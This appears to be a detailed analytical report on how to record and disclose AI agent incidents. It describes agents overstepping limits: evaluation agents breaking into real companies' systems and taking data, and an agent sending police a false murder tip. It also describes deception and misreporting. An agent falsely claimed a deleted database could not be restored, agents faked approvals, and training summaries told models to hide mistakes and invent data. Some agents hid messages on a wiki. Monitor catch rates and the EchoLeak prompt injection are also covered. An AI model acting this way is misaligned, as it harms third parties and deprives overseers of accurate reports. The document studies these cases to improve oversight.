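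None of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems were in scope. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators to list targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the agent no rule to follow.

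AISI's prompt was better but still incomplete. According to OpenAI, AISI identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no instructions on how the agents could use the internet. Either answer to a yes-or-no "scope stated" field would therefore be wrong, so the report should quote the prompt.

### What each tool call did

The fourth Anthropic incident began when the Opus 4.6 agent accidentally made its own target unreachable. It could no longer finish, so it used the command for giving up, which failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also began looking for other routes and eventually broke into the third party's systems. If a report gives the tool's name, version and supplier, an investigator can find which other runs had the same broken command and who needs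 to repair it.

Anthropic tested a fix by replaying the research model's run with instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its target.

The operator does not always supply the agent's tools. AISI let agents fetch their own tools, and some agents signed up for outside services. The tool supplier field therefore needs values for tools that came with the harness, tools the evaluator added, outside services, and tools the agent made or downloaded itself.

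The record needs to include each tool call's arguments, which are the details the agent sends with the call, such as an address or a search term. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the real and fictional companies had almost the same name, so a summary like "the agent accessed the company's website" could describe either permitted work or a break-in. The exact address shows which company's site the agent accessed. The record also needs the result of each call. Mythos 5 mistook the security scanners that installed its package for scripted actors in the exercise, and a report based only on its reasoning text would repeat that mistake.

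A side effect is whatever the call changed, which may happen later and on someone else's machine. The agent's single step of publishing the package led to code running on 15 systems. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 4.7 had extracted data, and added in September that the agent had also deleted a user account. The company that owns the database is best placed to confirm what it lost. Anthropic corrected its September account a day later. It had first written that the package was up for about 90 minutes and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The model had tried to enter several but got into only one. A side-effects field should therefore mark each effect as attempted, confirmed or unknown, and name whoever confirmed it.

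Failed calls are as informative as successful ones. Mythos 5 decided to publish its package at around action 67 and published it at around action 1,400. In between, it spent much of its time trying to get an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the phone number. A log of only successful calls would omit most of these attempts, and an agent trying to get money during a closed exercise is an obvious warning sign. For each blocked or rejected call, the report should record who or what refused it (the harness, an outside service or a person) and what the agent tried next.

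Approvals need the same detail. No person intervened in the Claude runs after the first instruction, so nobody approved publishing the package or any other step. In the AISI case, the agent faked an approval by using a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse its own code. According to Willison, it also left a message in the name of a bot, telling the next AI agent that the change was approved. A field that records only "approval given: yes" would not distinguish the endorsement or the message from a real approval. It should identify the approver, what gave them the authority to approve and how someone verified their identity.

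### Safeguards and the parties responsible

A report should list each safeguard separately, with its state during the run, who had switched it off and why, and whether it triggered. An entry of "safeguards off" would be only partly true for both cases. Anthropic's models ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but had been through safety training. AISI disabled the developers' classifiers but kept its own general security monitoring, which detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* adds that some of Mythos 5's internal guardrails still held it back from more extensive hacking.

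A report should also separate what safeguards did from what they might have done. Anthropic tested its July incidents against safeguards it uses elsewhere and found that the cyber classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The classifiers react to the exercise's instructions before the agent has done anything, which makes this result less impressive. But they also flagged over 40% of turns when given only the agent's actions, and one flag is enough to end a session. A different classifier, which checks an agent's actions before they run, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

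A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards had the weakest result, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent's reasoning text had led it to treat everything as simulated, and it flagged about 50% when that text was removed. The entry for a monitor should therefore include what it could read. All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own products, and the company has agreed to give METR broad access for an independent investigation.

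The parties also need more than one field. Anthropic developed Claude, wrote the prompts and supplied the harness with the broken command. Irregular built the environments and, according to ComplexDiscovery, operated them. If the form has only one "operator" field, either company could name the other. The form should have separate fields for who wrote the instructions, who configured the network, who was watching and who could stop the run. It should also list the host of any service the agent used, such as PyPI, and the affected third parties. Anthropic counts three affected third parties in July, but the package also ran on machines that Anthropic believes all belonged to security vendors, so the number could be as high as 17.

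Naming the evaluator lets its other clients check their own tests. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website during an exercise. ComplexDiscovery links Irregular to a similar case at Meta. In OpenAI's case, as in the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real site. Neither developer has named the site. Opus 4.7 found accounts on it that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind, so both developers' models may have attacked the same victim. If reports shared a reference number for each affected party, readers could tell whether the victim was the same without learning its name.

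## Deleted databases and sent messages: recording the state of recovery

An agent can delete a database or send a message with a single tool call. The owner may be able to restore the database, but nobody can unsend the message. A report therefore needs to record, for each affected system, what the owner has restored, what has been verified, and what cannot be undone.

### A database the agent said was gone

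In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had declared a code freeze, so the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the app's production database (the live one, not a test copy), which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its replies on X. The agent wrote that it had broken the freeze and had panicked on seeing empty query results, and it rated the damage at 95 out of 100.

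By Lemkin's account, the agent also told him that he could not get the data back, claiming that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. He later reported that this was wrong and that the rollback had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X within days and called it unacceptable. He wrote that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click, and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. The missing documentation would explain the false answer, since the agent responded without reliable information about the backups.

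Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a review of the incident. He also announced that Replit was starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically, would make the agent search the documentation, and was working on a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. The separation is the most important change because it takes away a permission, whereas the freeze was only an instruction that the agent could ignore. Most of this was still in progress when Masad announced it, so anyone writing a report that week should have marked each change as "announced" and updated the entry once Replit had implemented and tested it.

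A customer who believed the agent's false answer might have started rebuilding the data by hand while a good backup sat unused. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because a customer who wrongly believes the data is back may let the last good backup expire. Lemkin also complained that the agent had filled a database with some 4,000 invented people. An agent that does this could produce a "restored" table with the right number of rows and the wrong contents. Whoever checks the restored data therefore needs to compare actual records with a source the agent could not write to, such as an old export.

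The report should still include what the agent said, because that may have influenced what people did next. It should record the statement as a claim, with the time, the name of whoever checked it and the result. Here the entry would be "restore impossible", followed by "false: Lemkin restored the data by rollback".

### A tip nobody could take back

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic confirmed this in a report published on 9 October. The model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to passages quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. One page was about a homicide and had a tip form. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search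 Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. The agent also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

Anthropic had banned the agent from buying things, signing up for or logging in to websites, and giving out personal details. It had also told the agent not to "submit anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms. "Destructive" describes deleting a database better than it describes sending a false message. A ban on anything the agent can't undo would cover both, though the agent would have to recognise such a step before taking it. In another Anthropic test, Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before submitting it, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

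CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, so the police went 81 days without knowing about the tip, including nine days after Anthropic discovered it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay unacceptable. The Japanese report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, from ITmedia, dates the notification to 8 October, possibly because the company and the police met that day.

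Anthropic and the police could each verify a different part of this. Only Anthropic can vouch for the date it found the tip. According to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), the police searched their records after the notification, found the submission and confirmed that it was marked as spam. They also established that nobody had forwarded it to the unit that vets tips.

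Sending the tip was irreversible but had almost no consequences, and a report should record these facts separately. If a detective had read the tip, the police could have later marked it as false, but they could not have recovered the time spent on it or taken back a call to the victim's family.

The police credit the lucky outcome to their safeguards, which include human review. But no person reviewed this tip, and officials have not explained why it went to spam. Outsiders can't tell whether the filter would also have stopped a tip that included a name and a phone number.

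Anthropic thinks the agent was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. It also cautions that a model's own explanations are not enough to establish its motives, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The motive does not affect the recovery state, because the police still received a first-person statement about a murder.

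### Eight fields for each affected system

The table applies eight recovery fields to the two cases. "Not stated" means that the public statements described above do not settle the point.

| Field | What to enter | Replit | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped | Time, and which runs or products the stop covered | No stop reported | 28 September, for this test |
| Credentials revoked | Each password, key or token, when and by whom | Not stated | Not applicable: the agent did not log in |
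| Data restored | Fully, partly or not at all, and to what point in time | Restored by rollback; point in time not stated | Not applicable |
| Integrity checked | What somebody compared with what | Not stated | Police found no sign of compromised data |
| Copies held by others | Holder, contents, and whether deleted | None reported | Anthropic's trace |
| Irreversible effects | The effect, and what followed from it | Any entries made after the restore point | Police received a false statement; nobody acted on it |
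| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong, and for whom | Agent could reach live data until Replit separated the databases | A similar tip could get past the spam filter |
| Verified by | A name for each entry above | Lemkin, for the rollback | Anthropic for the stop, police for their own systems |

An incident report needs to record which agents were stopped as well as when. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The webpage test was not one of those evaluations, and Anthropic did not end it until 28 September. According to a press report that Novaknown cites, 19 of the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed on a State Department site date from August. The entry "Agent stopped: 23 July" would have been correct for the cybersecurity evaluations, but other agents kept submitting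 forms for weeks.

Stopping the agent also leaves its credentials valid. The TechRadar piece notes that the US agencies' guidance tells a laboratory to revoke only the credentials it controls, so the affected company has to revoke the rest. It also recommends searching for anything the agent left behind, such as published packages, newly authorised apps or notes for other agents. Material of this kind let agents regain administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July.

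Restoring a system does not make copied data secret again. Hugging Face could repair its servers, but it could not undo the agents' copying of four private code repositories. An agent's trace is an easily overlooked copy, since it may contain confidential data the agent read. Deleting the trace would protect the victim's privacy but destroy the best evidence of what happened. The entry for copies should therefore record who holds the trace, who can read it and when the holder will delete it.

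Late notification makes it harder to check integrity, because the victim needs its own logs. Logs are typically kept for 90 days, according to TechRadar. At that rate, an organisation notified after 81 days, as the Philadelphia police were, would have nine days left to save the logs from the day of the incident. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then logs kept for 90 days would be gone. "Integrity checked: no" can mean either that the check hasn't been done yet or that it is no longer possible, so the field needs a separate value for each.

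If an incident report names who verified the recovery, readers won't mistake one party's claim for two confirmations. After Anthropic's October report, the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government body that oversees AI, announced that the activity had ended. In its statement, quoted in The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the agency attributed this claim to Anthropic, so a registry that recorded "confirmed by government" would be wrong.

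Many incident forms reduce all of this to a status such as "open" or "resolved". Anthropic could have marked the Philadelphia case as resolved on 28 September, when it ended the test and added a validation step for future ones, even though the police would not hear of the tip for another nine days. Replit could have done the same once the rollback worked, although its agent might have been able to delete the database again.

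A resolved case may also need reopening. Anthropic found the transcripts of its fourth break-in only in August, while gathering material for METR. Each recovery entry should have its own date, and a later version of the report should be able to change one entry without closing or reopening the others.

### Letting the agent run again

Victims do most of the work of restoring their own systems, but the operator usually decides whether the agent may run again. Either can happen without the other. Lemkin got his data back and returned to using the agent, which he said soon broke a freeze again. In Philadelphia, the police had nothing to restore, but Anthropic ended the test.

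The events at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack show what can go wrong when an operator treats restoring a system as if it also corrected the agents' behavior. OpenAI resumed the evaluations once responders had rebuilt the shared server, although the agents' tasks and habits had not changed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

A report should record the restart as a separate decision, including who made it, which uses it covers, what changed beforehand and how the change was tested. The US agencies' key practices also set conditions for restarting an agent. A yes-or-no field for "agent restarted" is not enough, because some uses may resume with changes while others stay suspended or end. Anthropic, for example, has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot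 Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company has also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline or rebuilt them so that they do not reach live websites.

The change also has to fit the incident. In August Anthropic announced a classifier that blocks an agent's action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier would probably not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because the agent was supposed to use the internet in that test and it filled in an ordinary public form.

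Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block the behaviour described in its October report, and iXBT's article says the tools blocked every incident in it when Anthropic tested them. Replaying known incidents is a sensible minimum, and the TechRadar piece recommends the same kind of test to companies that use agents, but it is an easy test because Anthropic already knew the incidents when it built the tools. A restart entry should record whether the test included unfamiliar cases and whether the monitor acts before or after a tool call. An alert a minute after a deletion may still leave time to restore a backup, but a monitor has to block a false tip before the agent sends it.

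## What laboratories disclose by choice

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published rules for deciding which agent incidents it discloses and when. It had admitted on 5 September to keeping quiet about one incident, and had notified the Australian government of another on 10 September.

### The wiki and the Medicare database

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used the site as a message board, as Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. The researchers published their findings on 4 September,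 and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI's explanation was that the industry had no standard for such cases. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how it shares misalignment incidents. (Misalignment here means that a model ignores its instructions or does something its developer neither authorised nor would have wanted.) But the lack of a standard hadn't prevented OpenAI from disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack in July. The difference may be that Hugging Face had already gone public, whereas nobody outside the company was asking about the wiki.

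The wiki is still a good example of what existing rules handle badly. The Next Web points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. The damage was small, but anyone running similar agents would have wanted to know that the agents might improvise a message board on somebody else's website.

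The Australian case was more serious. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics database belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later confirmed that the agent had accessed public and non-public files and written files to an internal server, according to AI Central's newsletter *The Tireless Threat*. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

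AI Central says that this was three months after OpenAI detected the activity, which would mean OpenAI noticed it at about the time it happened. This is doubtful, because OpenAI found several of its other June incidents only in August or September. If it found this one in August too, most of the 84 days passed before OpenAI detected it, and OpenAI's decisions account only for the last few weeks. The newsletter also dates the wider activity to at least March, in which case 84 days understates the delay.

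### How a case gets published

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases. Any employee can flag a case, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks. Cases that are ready for disclosure go public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The third track is for larger investigations, which take longer and generally involve complex cases with third parties. The Hugging Face attack would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

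OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and it may hold back details for security, legal or responsible-disclosure reasons. An employee who wants a case published but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This appeal protects staff who disagree with their managers, but the final decision stays inside the company.

The firm deadlines therefore apply mainly to cases that affect nobody outside OpenAI. OpenAI has given itself the most time for cases where an agent enters another organisation's systems, which is when outsiders need information most urgently. A break-in may well take months to explain, but OpenAI could publish the fact that it happened, and the date, almost at once. The initial notice would suit this purpose, but it is optional. The two deadlines cover only publication, not how soon OpenAI must tell a victim.

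OpenAI's criteria for choosing cases reflect what researchers would find useful. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) says the company looks for evidence of how misalignment arises, what it looks like and where safeguards succeed or fail. It gives priority to new mechanisms, significant changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Another break-in of a familiar kind might therefore not qualify, however serious it was for the victim, and would then be missing from any count based on these disclosures. OpenAI says it leans towards publishing when a case's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators.

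### What the first ten reports contain

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Two concern the summaries that an agent writes for itself when a task exceeds the amount of text its model can handle at once. An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to 27 of these summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote summaries that included instructions to hide mistakes. One copy proposed inventing missing historical data and admitting it only if the user asked, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report.

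In the third case, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used an exposed API key (a credential for a software service) without permission, and then made up the figures. The other three reports describe unauthorised sharing. Models uploaded files from their tasks to public hosting sites, a group of agents did the same with a workbook, and models in training runs that were meant to be separate exchanged messages through an internal software repository.

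OpenAI added four more reports in October, all on events in June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its request. OpenAI rated this case critical, as well as a second case in which a model searching for public data got into an organisation's internal system. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, that model changed the system, kept its access after the changes had been reversed, took 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not tell its evaluators. In the third case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided, and in the fourth, a model accessed the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed.

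Press accounts of the ten reports show the following fields, though not every report has every field.

| Field | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | An unreleased model of the Astra family; a model of the GPT-5.6 Sol family |
| Date of the event | 18 July (summaries); 26 June (wallet) |
| Date of discovery | 9 August (summaries); September (wallet) |
| Severity | Critical, for two of the October cases |
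| Task | Find earnings figures for a California county |
| Action | Used an exposed key, then invented the figures |
| Extent | 27 summaries; 147,451 rows |
| Reasoning text | The model questioned whether it had permission to use the wallet, then went ahead |
| Scoring | An automated grader marked some of the hospital-data answers correct and others incorrect |
| Contributing fault | A badly configured file system kept the agents from sharing the workbook locally |
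| Response | OpenAI switched off live internet access during training |

The scoring field is the most useful addition to the fields from earlier cases. In training, a grader's marks determine which behaviour the model repeats, so an incident that earned a good mark may make the next one more likely. Forlini cites an essay in which Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, argues that earlier training may have rewarded the kind of cheating that led to the Hugging Face attack. Neither the usual security form nor the harm form has a field for this. A schema should include one, with "rewarded", "penalised", "mixed" and "not checked" as permitted values.

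Severity needs a published definition. In both critical cases, a model took data from another organisation's systems without permission, which may be what "critical" means. But Mediafax reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring would treat the workbook case, which involved no break-in, as P0, its highest priority. "Critical" may describe the consequences and "P0" how quickly someone must respond. If so, a registry that put both on one scale would mix two measurements.

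OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and do not show how common the behaviour is, but it does give a rate for one of them. Its monitoring detected instructions to conceal problems in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's, about an eighth the rate. A count of incidents could not have shown that improvement. The rates depend on OpenAI's own monitor, so an outsider would also need to know how many real cases it misses.

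Even a date can be ambiguous. Forlini dates the earliest incident on OpenAI's disclosure page to January, while Fried and Sabin date it to October 2025. Both may be right, because the report on uploaded files covers one event in October and another in January. A report on several events should date each one.

A reader also can't tell from Forlini's account whether the hospital data came from Australia. The website was a government site that OpenAI has not named, and the events took place in the same month as the Medicare access. These could be two separate incidents or the same incident described twice.

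### Slow to find, or slow to tell

Four cases have dates good enough to separate the time a company took to discover an incident from the time it took to publish it. Three are OpenAI's, with dates from Mediafax, Forlini and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The fourth is Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Case | Happened | Found | Published | Days to find | Days from finding to publication |
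|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September | 22 | 38 |
| Exposed key, invented figures | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September | 10 | 114 |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | By 16 October | 67–96 | Roughly 12–45 |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 | 11 |

The exposed key and wallet incidents both took about four months to become public. OpenAI knew about the key after ten days and then waited. Under the new framework, it would have published by about 10 June if the incident had needed only a minor investigation. The framework would have made much less difference to the wallet case, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about it.

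Only better monitoring can shorten that part. OpenAI says it now monitors all its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation traffic for misalignment. The most recent case on its page dates from 6 October, when a model working as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI had published the case by 16 October, which is encouraging, but one quick disclosure doesn't establish a trend.

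The average detection delay could rise even as monitoring improves. OpenAI is still going through old logs, which may take months, according to Arab48's *خرجوا من البيئة العازلة* (2026). Each old incident it finds will add a long delay to the average. Any figure for delay should therefore separate incidents found by live monitoring from those found by searching old records.

Arab48 also cites press reports that OpenAI had identified about 24 incidents by mid-September. A month later, OpenAI's page listed 19, at least one of them new. Some of the gap may be due to reports that combine several events, and some cases may still be under investigation. If OpenAI published the number of cases on each track, including those it had decided not to disclose, readers could tell what explains the gap.

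### How other developers disclose

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that three other developers, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also reported incidents months after they happened.

Anthropic has published a few long investigations, each covering several incidents, with experiments to test the causes and dated corrections. These are much better for understanding why an agent misbehaved, whereas OpenAI's short reports are easier to count and compare. Anthropic published the Philadelphia case nine business days after finding it, which is within OpenAI's 12-day target, though OpenAI would probably have put it on its slowest track because it was a third-party case.

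Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. AI Central reports that the test's fictional target had the same domain name as a real company, and that a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident and a similar one at OpenAI also involved a fictional target with the same name, or nearly the same name, as a real one. If any of the three companies had reported its incident early, the other two would have known to check the names in their tests.

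### Manifold's ledger

Manifold's ledger is the broadest attempt so far to measure what companies disclose. According to IT Brew, it held 59 cases as of 30 October, which took place between July 2025 and September 2026. A case qualifies if it was publicly reported and an agent took a harmful action its operator did not intend. Manifold then assesses which details the company revealed.

These percentages represent few incidents, with about 14 in the 24% that had a fully disclosed root cause and about seven in the 12% that had an exact model and version. Manifold also found that 92% of the "core details" of the agent's setup, such as the model and version, the standing instructions and the reasoning settings, were not entirely revealed. That figure combines details that companies mostly disclosed with details they didn't disclose at all. "A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family" would presumably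 count as incomplete, although it is far more specific than "an AI model".

Manifold sells security products for AI systems, so it stands to gain if customers think that AI companies hide a lot. Anyone can still check the ledger's dates against the published disclosures, but whether a root cause is "fully" disclosed is a matter of judgement. A second, independent coder would make the figure for full disclosure more convincing.

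A sample of publicised incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, how many incidents companies have found but not disclosed, or which company is safest. A company that publishes 19 cases looks worse in the sample than one that publishes none.

The true median time from first action to disclosure is probably longer than the reported 70 days, because the 30 October ledger omits incidents that had not yet been disclosed. An incident from 1 August, for example, could be included only if it was disclosed within 90 days. Slower cases will appear later, if at all. However, companies searched their old records after the Hugging Face attack and published a number of old cases at once, which may have raised the median above its usual level. The 70-day figure is good evidence that disclosure was slow during this period, but a poor baseline for judging whether disclosure gets faster.

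### Testing the reasons for withholding

Companies give several reasons for withholding information, and some are good. The strongest is security, because details of a break-in can help the next attacker until the victim has fixed the weakness. This is a reason to withhold the method, the location and any working credentials, but rarely the dates, the number of records or the name of the model.

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had posted 53 images, which users had uploaded to ChatGPT, on outside hosting sites. Arab48 reports that the hosts had removed most of them and were still working on the rest, so it made sense to keep the addresses secret. But OpenAI also did not say when the agents posted the images or whether they showed identifiable people. The date would help users work out whether their own images could be among the 53, without helping an attacker.

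According to AI Central, OpenAI can't identify the users because its systems can't link the images back to accounts. A report should therefore record their identity as "not established". The missing date matters more because a public notice is the only way to reach these users.

Companies also say that they need to finish investigating. Anthropic gave this reason for waiting nine days to tell the Philadelphia police. Hal Lonas, technology chief of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that firms have to balance responsibility against having their facts in order, but that 70 days "might as well be two years". OpenAI's framework weakens the argument further because, Mediafax reports, it is meant to speed up publication even when the cause and the remedy are still uncertain. A company that can publish a case before it understands the cause can also tell the victim.

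Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that companies may need to contact their software's users before going public. This is a good reason to delay a public report by days, if the company uses the time to warn those users. In the wiki case, OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident for weeks, and the public learned of it from outside researchers.

None of these reasons explains why so few disclosures identify the exact model. A company may want to keep an unreleased model secret, but it could give the model a permanent code name and use it in every report, so that readers could link incidents involving the same model. Nelson suggests the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly disclosed security flaw its own entry, as an imperfect but workable starting point for agent disclosures.

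## A research proposal: fields chosen to reveal causes

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE number, and Microsoft has fixed it. An attacker could send a user an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal the user's confidential data without the user doing anything. The public notices describe this sequence but don't explain why Copilot followed the hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues use the case to show how an accurate account of an incident can leave its cause unexplained.

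The paper lists the ways an agent can fail, identifies the information that would confirm or rule out each one, and chooses the contents of a report accordingly. This approach comes from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. The paper dates from 2025, before the large incidents of 2026, so those incidents are a fair test of the proposal.

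### System, context and cognition

System factors are design and development choices that stay the same wherever the agent runs, so one of them can cause a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They arise from the other two and are closest to the harm in the causal chain.

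| Factor | Where the problem lies | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback | Users reward agreeable answers over correct ones |
| System | Learning methods | Further training on one task makes a model forget other material |
| System | Standing instructions | After a change to its instructions, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations |
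| System | Harness | A coding agent can't fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages |
| Contextual | Task | A car dealer's sales agent does unrelated research for a customer |
| Contextual | Tools | A query limit cuts a support agent off from order histories |
| Contextual | Information | A web page contains hidden instructions |
| Cognitive | Observation | An agent overlooks existing code and plans to write it again |
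| Cognitive | Understanding | It doesn't realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | It builds its own card form when a safer one is available |
| Cognitive | Action | It leaves out error handling |

The four cognitive errors all come from one example, a coding agent that adds the payment service Stripe to a web application. Ezell and colleagues stress that these categories describe flaws in what an agent produces and don't imply a human-like mind. The categories help investigators find patterns. For example, if a model refuses a malicious request in plain English but follows it in encoded form, an investigator who files this under "understanding" might next test the same request in other languages.

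System factors can be hard for even the developer to identify. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. A field for system factors therefore has to accept several entries, including tentative ones.

The categories also overlap. Missing error messages, for example, appear in the paper as both a harness fault and a tool problem. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to file a factor under whichever category suggests a useful fix. This works well within one investigation, but two investigators could code the same incident differently, so a registry that counts causes would need a stricter rule.

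### What to report and what to keep

The paper sorts the information an investigator needs into three kinds. For each kind, it separates what a report should include by default from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask.

| Kind of information | In the report | Kept and supplied on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and harness component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
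| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation; exact model and system version; non-sensitive settings | Architecture, training methods and data, test results and change logs; in severe cases, access to the harness code or the model itself |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, services reached, instructions, access requirements, user data collected | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

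The division mostly follows how sensitive the information is. Logs can identify users and system documents can reveal trade secrets, whereas much of the information about tools is already public. For online documentation, Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

The proposal includes separate logs for each component to show which one failed, the exact version so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system, and change logs to show whether a recent update introduced the problem. It also includes training records, which can make a vague cause more precise. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, attributes one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". With training records, an investigator could check whether the bias came from the developer's instructions to the people rating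 the chatbot's answers.

Some facts don't appear in any log. If a browser agent's log consists of screenshots, it may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Users may also be the only ones who know which accounts they connected, so the paper suggests asking them to volunteer such details, as many software companies do.

For tools, the division is in the wrong place. The report would list what a tool could do but leave what the agent did with it in the file. A report on the Opus 4.7 break-in could then omit the web address that shows the agent was attacking a real company. The report should include the tool call that went out of scope, with sensitive values removed.

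Cognitive errors have a similar problem. According to the paper's chart, only three kinds of logged information help identify them: reasoning text, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. Much of the first two would probably stay in the file, so someone who read only the report would learn a fair amount about the agent's circumstances but little about its errors.

### EchoLeak, factor by factor

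Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak using public information. The system factor is that Copilot's harness neither detected the malicious input nor stopped confidential data from going to an untrusted outsider. The contextual factor is that an attacker could put a message in an inbox Copilot could read.

The cognitive error may have been a failure of understanding, in which Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or a failure of decision-making, in which it recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway. The email and the leak are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which error occurred without the reasoning text. Fixing the first requires clearer labels on outside text, so that the model can tell whose instructions it is reading, and fixing the second requires training in whose instructions take priority.

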